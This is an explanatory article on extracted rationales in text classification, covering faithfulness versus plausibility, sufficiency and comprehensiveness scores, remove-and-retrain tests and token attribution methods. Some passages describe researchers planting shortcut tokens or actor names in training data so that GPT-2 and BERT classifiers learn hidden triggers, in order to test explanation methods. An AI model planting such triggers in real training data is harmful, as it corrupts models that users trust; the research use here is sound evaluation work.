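# Extracted rationales in text classification: faithfulness, plausibility, and explanations made of several passages

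## What an extracted rationale is, and the two ways to judge it

An extracted rationale is a part of an input text that someone offers as the reason for a machine-learning model's output. Researchers in natural language processing also call it a highlight or an extractive explanation, because it is usually shown as a few marked words in the original text. It contains only words from the input, unlike an explanation that a model generates in new sentences. Most work on rationales concerns text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews, or court cases that do and do not involve a violation of a right.

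*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In a simplified version of the example, a classifier labels this review negative, and there are two candidate highlights to explain the label. One marks "disappointed", which most readers would accept because negative reviews often express disappointment. The other marks "Iran", which looks like an error. But suppose that "Iran" occurred mostly in negative reviews in the training data, that changing it to "Hawaii" turns the label positive, and that deleting "disappointed" leaves the label unchanged. Then "Iran" is the real reason for the label, even though "disappointed" is the more convincing highlight.

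The highlight on "Iran" is faithful because it accurately reflects what the model relied on. The highlight on "disappointed" is plausible, which means that it convinces people or matches what they would have marked themselves. A rationale can include several fragments, where a fragment is one uninterrupted stretch of highlighted text. Someone who marked both "Interesting movie" and "so short" would have produced one rationale made of two fragments.

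The Iran review is invented, but classifiers do learn shortcuts of this kind. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they planted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. On negative test reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell from 70% with the original names to 33% when the researchers swapped in the "positive" actor. On positive reviews, swapping in the "negative" actor lowered it from 84% to 54%.

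### Tokens, probabilities and masks

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every category, then converts the scores into predicted probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. Eshuijs and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-2 a prompt in which "A" stood for negative and "B" for positive, and calculated the probabilities from the model's scores for those two letters alone. A predicted probability measures how strongly the computation favours a label, so 0.9 does not mean that the label is right nine times in ten. Probabilities are useful for studying explanations because they can change when the label does not. Deleting a word, for example,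 may lower the probability of the label from 0.9 to 0.6.

A mask is a list of values, one per unit of text, that records which units to keep. If each of the thirteen words in the Iran review counts as one token, the highlight on "Iran" corresponds to the mask

h = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and the highlight on "disappointed" has its 1 in ninth place instead. To apply the mask, a program keeps the tokens marked 1 and replaces the rest with an uninformative filler. It can also do the reverse, blanking out the highlighted words and keeping everything else. Running the classifier on both versions and comparing the probabilities with the original ones is the idea behind the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, the commonest tests of faithfulness. The units can equally be sentences or paragraphs.

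### Four combinations

Faithfulness and plausibility vary independently, so a highlight can have both, either or neither. The table goes through the possibilities for the Iran review.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The label depended on "disappointed", and the highlight marks "disappointed" | The label depended on "Iran", and the highlight marks "Iran" |
| **Unfaithful** | The label depended on "Iran", but the highlight marks "disappointed" | The label depended on "Iran", but the highlight marks "about the" |

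The dangerous rationales are those that are plausible but unfaithful. As Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, such an explanation can deceive users into believing that a model follows reasoning it does not follow. Someone shown "disappointed" would conclude that the classifier had merely misjudged a mild complaint, and would go on trusting it with other reviews of films about Iran.

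A faithful but implausible highlight is unpleasant to look at but often the most useful of the four, because it can show a developer what to fix. It is also hard to recognise. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) illustrates this with a positive film review and two highlights, one on the words a person would choose and one on words that seem irrelevant. Both may be faithful, each to its own classifier. A reader who sees an odd highlight cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is bad. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a real case, in which four common scoring methods were applied to one prediction by BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest importance score in the sentence, two gave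 it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

A rationale in the top left cell can still come from a poor classifier. Researchers have found BERT classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A highlight on that phrase would be faithful, and few readers would object to it. The label can also be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that language models give of their own answers, notes that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful account of how the model reached it.

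### Why faithfulness needs its own test

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the standard argument for keeping the two properties apart in another of their papers, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They observed that many researchers evaluated explanations without naming the property they were measuring, or treated evidence for one property as evidence for the other. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual basis. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) adds that such an explanation can look principled while concealing a biased or arbitrary pattern.

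Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful human reviewers could not tell whether a highlight is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Reviewers can only report whether a highlight makes sense to them, which is plausibility. Comparing a highlight with passages that annotators marked in advance also measures plausibility. Annotators mark what ought to matter, but an explanation method also has to work on the model's mistakes, where what did matter may well be different.

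They also reject the subtler proposal of measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights never reflected the model's reasoning. Real systems are less clear-cut, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect. Researchers now often treat helpfulness as a separate property. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls it utility and lists it beside faithfulness and plausibility.

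The argument against human judgment seems right about people looking at highlights, but it does not rule out people experimenting on models. Someone can swap "Iran" for "Hawaii" and see whether the label changes without judging whether "Iran" is a sensible reason. Bastings and colleagues went further and built classifiers whose reasons they knew beforehand. They added artificial tokens to training texts so that the tokens alone determined the label, then trained BERT and an older type of network, the LSTM, on these texts. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, these classifiers scored at least 99.7%, against 50% for the same architectures trained on the original data. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. However, this test only shows how well a method finds simple planted patterns, and the patterns that classifiers learn from ordinary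 text may be harder to find.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it leaves information out and will diverge from the real process for some inputs. A long enough search will find such an input, so in their view, papers that used a counterexample to declare a method unfaithful were proving something that was bound to be true. They asked instead for measures of when a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for particular kinds of input. For example, a method might be reliable for film reviews but not for question answering.

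A graded notion needs a scale, and here the paper left a gap that its authors acknowledged. They traced the tests then in use to three assumptions, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

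Highlights rely on the last of these, which is doubtful even for short phrases. In "3 out of 10", the "3" means little without the words after it. Later in 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", and it still is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three established measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness among them, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Calling one explanation "more faithful" than another therefore means little unless the measure is named. They conclude that the general definition leaves choices open, and that evaluators have to justify those choices by the use they have in mind.

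Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a goal. Resck and colleagues train classifiers on human-marked passages to make their explanations more plausible, and argue that this is acceptable as long as the explanations stay faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of this goal. They argue that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision, and that a system built to persuade serves a different purpose. The two positions are closer than they seem, because changing what a classifier relies on differs from changing what it displays. But Resck and colleagues' defence holds only if someone can check that the explanations are faithful.

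### From annotators' reasons to models' reasons

The word "rationale" first referred to human reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the phrases in each review that justified its label, with the aim of training classifiers on fewer examples. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple model by present standards, and its only input was which words occurred in a review. The highlights were used to train the classifier, not to explain its output.

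The annotations also showed that people differ in what they would mark, so a highlight can match one person's reasons well and another's poorly. Two paid students worked from the same guidelines, but one marked about five phrases per review and the other about ten. Of the first student's phrases, 70% overlapped with something the second had marked, while 42% of the second student's phrases overlapped with something the first had marked.

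Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a neural network to select the passages itself, without human markings to learn from. The selected text was meant to be short and coherent, and to give nearly the same prediction as the whole input. For a beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the target was a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". About 96% of the words their best model selected for appearance were in sentences that annotators had assigned to that topic, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights, a network's internal weighting of its input words. The 96% figure measures agreement with people, so it is evidence of plausibility. The argument for faithfulness was that the part of the network making the prediction received only the selected words.

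Researchers still use "rationale" in both senses. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing rationales, uses it both for the snippets that annotators marked and for those that models extract. It scores the extracted snippets on agreement with annotators and on faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg object to the term altogether because "rationalization" suggests a human intention behind the selection, and they prefer "highlight".

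### Why one passage is often too few

Film reviews rarely contain only one reason. The annotator who marked most of the data for Zaidan and colleagues highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases per review as rationales. Extraction methods have often favoured fewer fragments. Lei and colleagues penalised every switch between selected and unselected words during training to avoid a scatter of isolated words, so each additional fragment increased the penalty. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also favours a sparse rationale made of consecutive text instead of single words, but allows several such stretches.

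Limiting a rationale to one passage is hard to defend for long documents. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) collected almost 17,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, averaging about 2,800 tokens each. Their classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text, accepts 512 tokens at a time, so they split the documents into chunks and combined the results. They also changed one extraction method to return several passages per text instead of one, arguing that a legal decision can rarely rest on a single passage. For example, a complaint about slow proceedings might depend on one paragraph that gives the dates and another, pages later, that shows who caused the delay. Highlighting both does not show whether the classifier's output depended on the two together or would have been the same with either one alone.

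## Testing faithfulness by removing and keeping text

If a passage was the reason for a label, the classifier should give nearly the same output for the passage alone and be less confident in the label when the passage is removed. *ERASER* expressed these two expectations as formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively.

Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text x. Let p(r) be the probability of the same class on the rationale r alone, and p(x∖r) its probability on the text without the rationale. Then

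sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative with probability 0.90. That probability falls to 0.80 when the classifier is given only the rationale, and to 0.55 when it is given the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is the first drop, 0.10, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.35. Sufficiency in this raw form measures a loss, so lower is better, while for comprehensiveness higher is better. Both scores use the probability of the class predicted for the full review, even if the classifier labels an altered copy differently.

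Sun uses a coarser version of both scores that records only whether the label changes. In a task with two classes, the rationale above would fail Sun's comprehensiveness test, because removing it leaves negative as the predicted label, with a probability of 0.55. But the drop in probability shows that the classifier lost most of its confidence.

Either raw score can be negative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give the example of a film review in which annotators highlighted "the greatest family-oriented". The classifier was more confident that the review was positive when it saw only these words, so the rest of the sentence must have lowered its confidence. The researchers conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding text more than the strength of the rationale, and propose renaming it "contextual impact". They tested four language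 models that are small by current standards (110 to 160 million parameters). Averaged over whole datasets, the scores of human highlights were positive with BERT but mostly negative with ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT from 2024.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the models usually classified the texts with the worst sufficiency scores more accurately than those with the best. This is partly a result of how they computed the scores. They tracked the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, and when a classifier is wrong about the full text, that probability is already low and can't fall much further.

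Many extraction methods give every token an importance score instead of a yes or no. To turn the scores into a rationale, *ERASER* takes the top k tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Since any single k is somewhat arbitrary, it also averages over several lengths. If r_k stands for the tokens down to level k, and there are B levels, then

average comprehensiveness = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖r_k)], summed from k = 0 to B

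The five levels are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. If removing them lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40, the average is 1.10/6, or about 0.18. The sum is divided by six because the average also includes k = 0, where nothing is removed. A method scores well by ranking the most influential tokens first, because those tokens are then removed at all five levels. Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that only the top tokens are kept.

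An average like this means little without a reference point, so *ERASER* also scored random rankings. One of its datasets, FEVER, pairs claims with Wikipedia text that supports or refutes them. On FEVER, ranking tokens by a BERT-based classifier's attention weights gave an average sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random tokens. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text, scored 0.014. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.097 and random tokens 0.330, so the attention ranking was informative there.

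### Comparing with blank input

Random tokens can do well when a classifier already favours one class before it has read anything. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, correct for this by running the classifier on blank input too. They reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and replace negative differences with zero:

Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

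Comp(r) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r))

They call the gap between the full text and blank input the null difference:

N = max(0, p(x) − p(blank))

No rationale should do much worse than blank input on sufficiency, or much better than the whole text on comprehensiveness. N therefore sets the scale for both normalised scores:

normalised sufficiency = (Suff(r) − Suff(blank)) / (1 − Suff(blank))

normalised comprehensiveness = Comp(r) / N

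The denominator in the first formula also equals N. If a result is below 0, Carton and colleagues set it to 0, and if it is above 1, they set it to 1.

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gives the negative class a probability of 0.50 on blank input. Then N is 0.40, Suff(r) is 0.90 and Suff(blank) is 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.75, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. So the rationale alone provides three quarters of the confidence that the full text adds over blank input, and deleting it from the full text removes seven eighths. The two fractions need not add up to one, because the same words can have different effects on their own and alongside the rest of the text.

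*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses the same formulas but defines the blank input differently. It keeps a sequence of the original length and fills it with zeros, whereas Carton and colleagues delete the tokens, leaving an empty text. A classifier may respond differently to the two, so normalised scores are comparable only between studies that use the same blank input.

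Normalisation can show that an apparent property of the rationales belongs to the classifier. Using RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, Carton and colleagues found that removing the human rationale on FEVER had a larger effect for refuted claims than for supported ones. The gap closed after normalisation, which suggests that the classifier tended to predict "supported" by default. However, comparing different classifiers remains risky. In five of six datasets, the human rationales had lower raw sufficiency for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models. Even within a single training run, the normalised scores kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

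The normalised scores fail when blank input already receives the predicted class with about the same probability as the full text, because both formulas then divide by an N close to zero. This happened in WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. RoBERTa had learned to predict "no attack" unless something in the comment suggested an attack, so it also predicted "no attack" for empty text. The annotators had nothing to highlight in the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", and this empty rationale got a reversed sufficiency of 0.971. N for that comment was therefore 0.029, and a change of 0.01 in p(r) would move the normalised score by about a third of its range. If blank input gets a probability as high as the full text or higher, N is exactly zero and the scores are undefined.

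Carton and colleagues regard the low normalised sufficiency of the "no attack" rationales as a correction, since an empty highlight should not count as a good one. That seems fair for the class as a whole, but for a single comment the score may be mostly noise. The comment was also given this label because it contained no insults, and no formula can make up for the fact that absent words can't be highlighted or deleted. For such texts it is safer to report the four probabilities themselves.

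### Why length has to be equal

Under these formulas, the whole text is the best possible rationale. If r is the whole text, p(r) is 0.90, and removing r leaves a blank input, for which p is 0.50, so both normalised scores are 1. Longer rationales tend to score better for the same reason, so a comparison between two methods is fair only if both may select the same amount of text.

Researchers have controlled for explanation length in several ways. *ERASER* fixes one length per dataset or averages over the five levels. Chrysostomou and Aletras let the length vary from text to text but cap it at the fixed length used by competing methods, which is 10% or 20% of the text depending on the dataset. Sun compares explanations made of single tokens with those made of longer spans, where the top five spans can cover far more words than the top five tokens. Sun therefore counts the distinct tokens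 that one span-based method covers at each level and holds every other method to that number. But equal percentages do not make different datasets comparable. A fifth of a 20-word sentence is four words, while a fifth of a 2,800-token court case is 560 tokens, far more than most readers would accept as a highlight.

Two rationales of equal length can contain different amounts of padding. Carton and colleagues detect it by deleting progressively more random tokens from a rationale and plotting sufficiency and comprehensiveness as it shrinks. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the tokens were irrelevant or redundant. The comprehensiveness curve helps to distinguish the two, because each deleted token returns to the rest of the text. If the token is informative on its own, the classifier can use it there, and comprehensiveness drops quickly. If it is useless, or useful only with its neighbours,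 comprehensiveness drops slowly. The human highlights in film reviews were largely redundant. Those in MultiRC, a set of questions whose answers depend on several sentences, behaved as if their tokens were useful only together.

Rationales can also score well because they were selected for a high score. In one experiment, Chrysostomou and Aletras ran several scoring methods on each text and kept the rationale whose removal changed the output most. These rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of any single method in all four datasets, but they had been selected for nearly the same property. Their sufficiency is better evidence because it wasn't used to select them. It was significantly higher in 18 of 24 comparisons.

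### The problem of unfamiliar input

The main objection to all these scores is that cut-up text is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A review reduced to four words, or one with a fifth of its words missing, may get an odd output because the classifier was not trained on such text. A fall in probability would then be weak evidence of how important the missing words were.

The clearest demonstration comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the useful information, but the original classifier could not use it because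 it had not been trained on such pictures.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept the concern but think this argument for it is incomplete. When one particular trained model changes its output, it is clear that it did so because someone replaced some tokens. The problem, in their view, is where the model's response to strange input comes from.

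Hase and colleagues imagine training BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a dictionary of emotional words. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with BERT's mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word, and compare the two outputs. Every such comparison depends on what the model predicts for the mask token alone. But the mask token never occurred in the training data, so that prediction must come largely from the model's random starting weights and from technical settings. The importance scores therefore also depend on these factors. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data, and Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for explanations that do not.

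How tokens are removed affects how strange the resulting input is. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and took the classifier's remaining accuracy as a sign of how well it handled the altered input. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with the mask token and making the network ignore their positions. Replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 percentage points worse for BERT on film reviews, and deleting them was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa. Averaging over plausible replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse, although it produces the most natural text. The method does not always matter this much, since Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deleting and from masking.

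A more thorough approach is to train the classifier on incomplete texts too, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and had the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. On incomplete texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fillers almost disappeared.

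Training on cut-up text also changed the faithfulness scores, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison. On SNLI, where the task is to classify the logical relation between two sentences, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the label. With ordinary BERT classifiers, Anchors had the better average sufficiency, losing 11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME. With classifiers also trained on cut-up text, LIME did better, losing 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors. Scores were often worse after the additional training, which they attribute to how ordinary classifiers behave on strange input. Without that training, it is easier to find some subset of words that produces a near-certain prediction, whether or not those words have much effect on the classifier's predictions for ordinary text.

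This remedy requires additional training, which produces a different classifier, and the scores describe that classifier instead of the original. A developer can use the remedy from the start, but an outside auditor cannot apply it to a model that is already in use. It also doesn't remove the problem completely. The training copies keep random tokens, whereas extraction methods choose theirs deliberately, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the influence of random starting values is gone.

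*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines training on masked text with a check that each masked input still resembles the training data. Its test masks the most important tokens (for example, the top 10%), recomputes the importance scores for the remaining tokens, and repeats this until every token is masked. The scores count as faithful only if accuracy falls further than it does with random masking. The scores are recomputed because texts contain redundant clues, so once the best one is masked, the classifier may rely on another that had seemed unimportant.

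### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues took a different route, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests an extraction method in four steps:

1. Compute importance scores for every example in the training and test data, using the original model.
2. Replace the most important part of each example, for instance the top 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data and measure their accuracy on the altered test data.
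4. Repeat this for other percentages and compare the results with those for random removal.

If the method found the informative parts, removing them should reduce accuracy faster than removing random parts. Unfamiliar input no longer explains a drop in accuracy, because the new models were trained only on altered examples.

One test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. It removed features using the worst possible ranking, with the twelve useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve useless features (75%) were gone. On photographs, three popular scoring methods seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than random removal and often did worse.

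ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. A more serious drawback is that ROAR tests retrained models instead of the one whose output needed explaining. For example, if reviews of Iranian films usually mention Tehran as well, a new classifier trained with "Iran" removed from every review can learn to use "Tehran" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then show no fall in accuracy, even though the original classifier relied on "Iran" for its label.

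Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that accuracy should fall once the last of the redundant features is removed, which is why they test removing many different percentages of the features. They also argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed parts were very probably informative to the original model. This second claim seems too strong. A fall shows that the removed words helped to predict the label, but the original classifier might have used a shortcut instead. A method that picked out the words most useful for the task could do well on ROAR without revealing much about any particular model. And since the test yields one accuracy figure for a whole dataset, it cannot show whether the highlight on any one text was faithful.

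Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and dealt with part of the redundancy problem. Their version removes tokens in stages, retraining the model and recomputing the importance scores each time. Once "Iran" is removed, for example, the next round would rank "Tehran" highest and remove it too. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and with older LSTM networks, and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a good result on film reviews is weak evidence that the same method will be faithful on court cases.

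Retraining may also favour certain kinds of explanation for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry importance maps. It is not obvious what would correspond to blurriness in text.

Researchers can also retrain a classifier on the kept text instead of the rest. Carton and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on human rationales alone. They compared it with the usual classifier, trained on full texts, which they tested on both full texts and rationales alone. In four of six datasets, at least one of the two classifiers was more accurate on rationales than the usual classifier was on full texts. Accuracy did not follow the sufficiency score. When given only rationales, the usual classifier became more accurate on MultiRC, where reversed sufficiency was 0.85, but less accurate on a set of film review snippets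 with an almost identical score. Retraining on rationales shows whether they contain enough to learn the task from, not whether an existing classifier used them. Hooker and colleagues found retraining on the kept input less useful for comparing methods because almost every selection of pixels gave similar accuracy.

### When the scores disagree

Even with equal lengths and familiar input, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations, as Shanklin and colleagues proved. The third measure in their proof, infidelity, applies to methods that give each token a number. Infidelity treats those numbers as predictions. If a token has the score 0.35, deleting it should lower the probability by 0.35. The criterion takes the difference between the predicted and the observed change, squares it, and averages over many alterations of the text, so lower is better:

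infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

Even a three-word review, "Dull, not funny", can produce the conflict. Suppose a classifier gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being negative. That probability falls to 0.85 without "dull", 0.55 without "not", and 0.88 without "funny". It is 0.80 for "dull" alone and 0.60 for "not" alone. The table compares three sets of importance scores. The highest-scoring word in each set is the rationale, and infidelity is averaged over the three single-word deletions.

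| | Scores for "dull", "not", "funny" | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.35, 0.05, 0.02 | "dull" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **B** | 0.05, 0.95, 0.02 | "not" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| **C** | 0.05, 0.35, 0.02 | "not" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |

A beats B on sufficiency and infidelity but loses on comprehensiveness. A also beats C on sufficiency but loses on infidelity. So any two of these criteria rank some pair of explanations differently. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict here because "dull" is enough for a negative label, but the review stays negative without it. "Not" alone is weak evidence for that label, but removing it makes "funny" count as praise.

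Such reversals can occur even without a word like "funny", which lowers the label's score. Shanklin and colleagues prove this using a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and all three reversals still occur.

To explain where the disagreement comes from, they divide every criterion into three parts. The first is a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model. Next comes an assessment, a rule for what counts as a favourable response to each comparison. An aggregation rule then combines the assessments into one number. In their notation,

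Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for the predicted class. The symbol ν stands for the comparisons, ℓ for the assessment and A for the aggregation. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the text without the rationale, the assessment is the fall in probability, and there is nothing to combine. The averaged version has the same assessment but more comparisons. Infidelity differs in its assessment, since it rewards accurate predictions of the change and not large changes. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this form. ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

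Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why criteria for faithfulness might disagree. People might have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, they might measure the same quantity with different amounts of error, or the definition of faithfulness might not settle what an explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third reason, and if they are right, better measurement will not end the disagreement. A highlight on "dull" could mean that this word was enough for the label, or that the label depended on it. In the example, the first claim is true and the second is nearly false, but the highlight doesn't show which one its maker intended.

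This is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, whose formulas clearly measure different things, but measurement error matters just as much. An evaluator can have good reasons to choose comprehensiveness and still get a misleading value because the classifier reacts strangely to gaps in the text. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, and note that some choices, such as what to put in place of removed features, may belong to either category.

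They name three kinds of consideration that can justify a choice. Explanatory considerations concern the form of the explanation and what it is supposed to explain, institutional ones come from rules about what it must disclose, and normative ones come from the purposes of disclosure. They apply these to the notices that lenders in the United States must send to people they refuse credit. A notice has to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the regulation requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

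Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons automatically. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the threshold over an applicant with an excellent record, for three reasons. The notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, one of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or just above the passing score, and applicants are supposed to learn where they fell short.

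Shanklin and colleagues find no such agreement on factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but naming the factors behind it would be more helpful to the applicant. They leave the choice between these approaches open, and say that anyone who ranks reasons by their share must explain why that share should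 decide what the notice discloses.

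## Extracting rationales from a trained model

Post hoc extraction finds a rationale for a trained classifier without changing the classifier. Most methods first score every token for its influence on the output, a step called feature attribution, and then turn the scores into a highlight. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared six scoring methods, most of which are still in wide use.

### Six ways to score a token

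Networks such as BERT process a text by repeatedly mixing information from all its tokens, and attention weights set how much each token contributes. Because the weights add up to one, they resemble importance scores, and the simplest method uses them that way. But a large weight shows only that the network took in a lot of information from a token, and that information may not have affected the label.

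Scaled attention is meant to correct this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the weight changes slightly. A token then scores highly only if it has both a large weight and an effect on the output.

Input-times-gradient applies gradients to the text itself. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method computes a gradient for each of these numbers, multiplies the two, and adds up the products:

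s_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i and f is the classifier's score for the predicted class. The result estimates how far f would fall if x_i were set to zero, assuming that f changes linearly, which it often does not. Once a classifier is nearly certain, a small change to any word barely changes f, so the gradients can be close to zero even for the words that made the classifier certain.

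Integrated gradients addresses this problem by starting from an uninformative baseline b, such as a text of the same length made of zeros, and moving towards the real text in m small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

s_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i, computed at b + (k/m)(x − b) and summed from k = 1 to m

DeepLIFT also compares the text with a reference input, but it skips the intermediate steps. It records how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on the reference. Then it works backwards from the output, dividing the output's difference among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the tokens.

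LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the text with random tokens masked or deleted, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to predict the classifier's output based on which tokens remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A token's coefficient in the linear model is its score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, whereas people who ask what a word contributed usually mean the effect of removing it. It also objects that methods like LIME, which do remove words, rely on the classifier's response to unfamiliar input. Researchers still apply these methods to much larger models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME to study language models after removing some of their attention layers. *Layer-wise Target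 Propagation* (2026) compares its own method with attention, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

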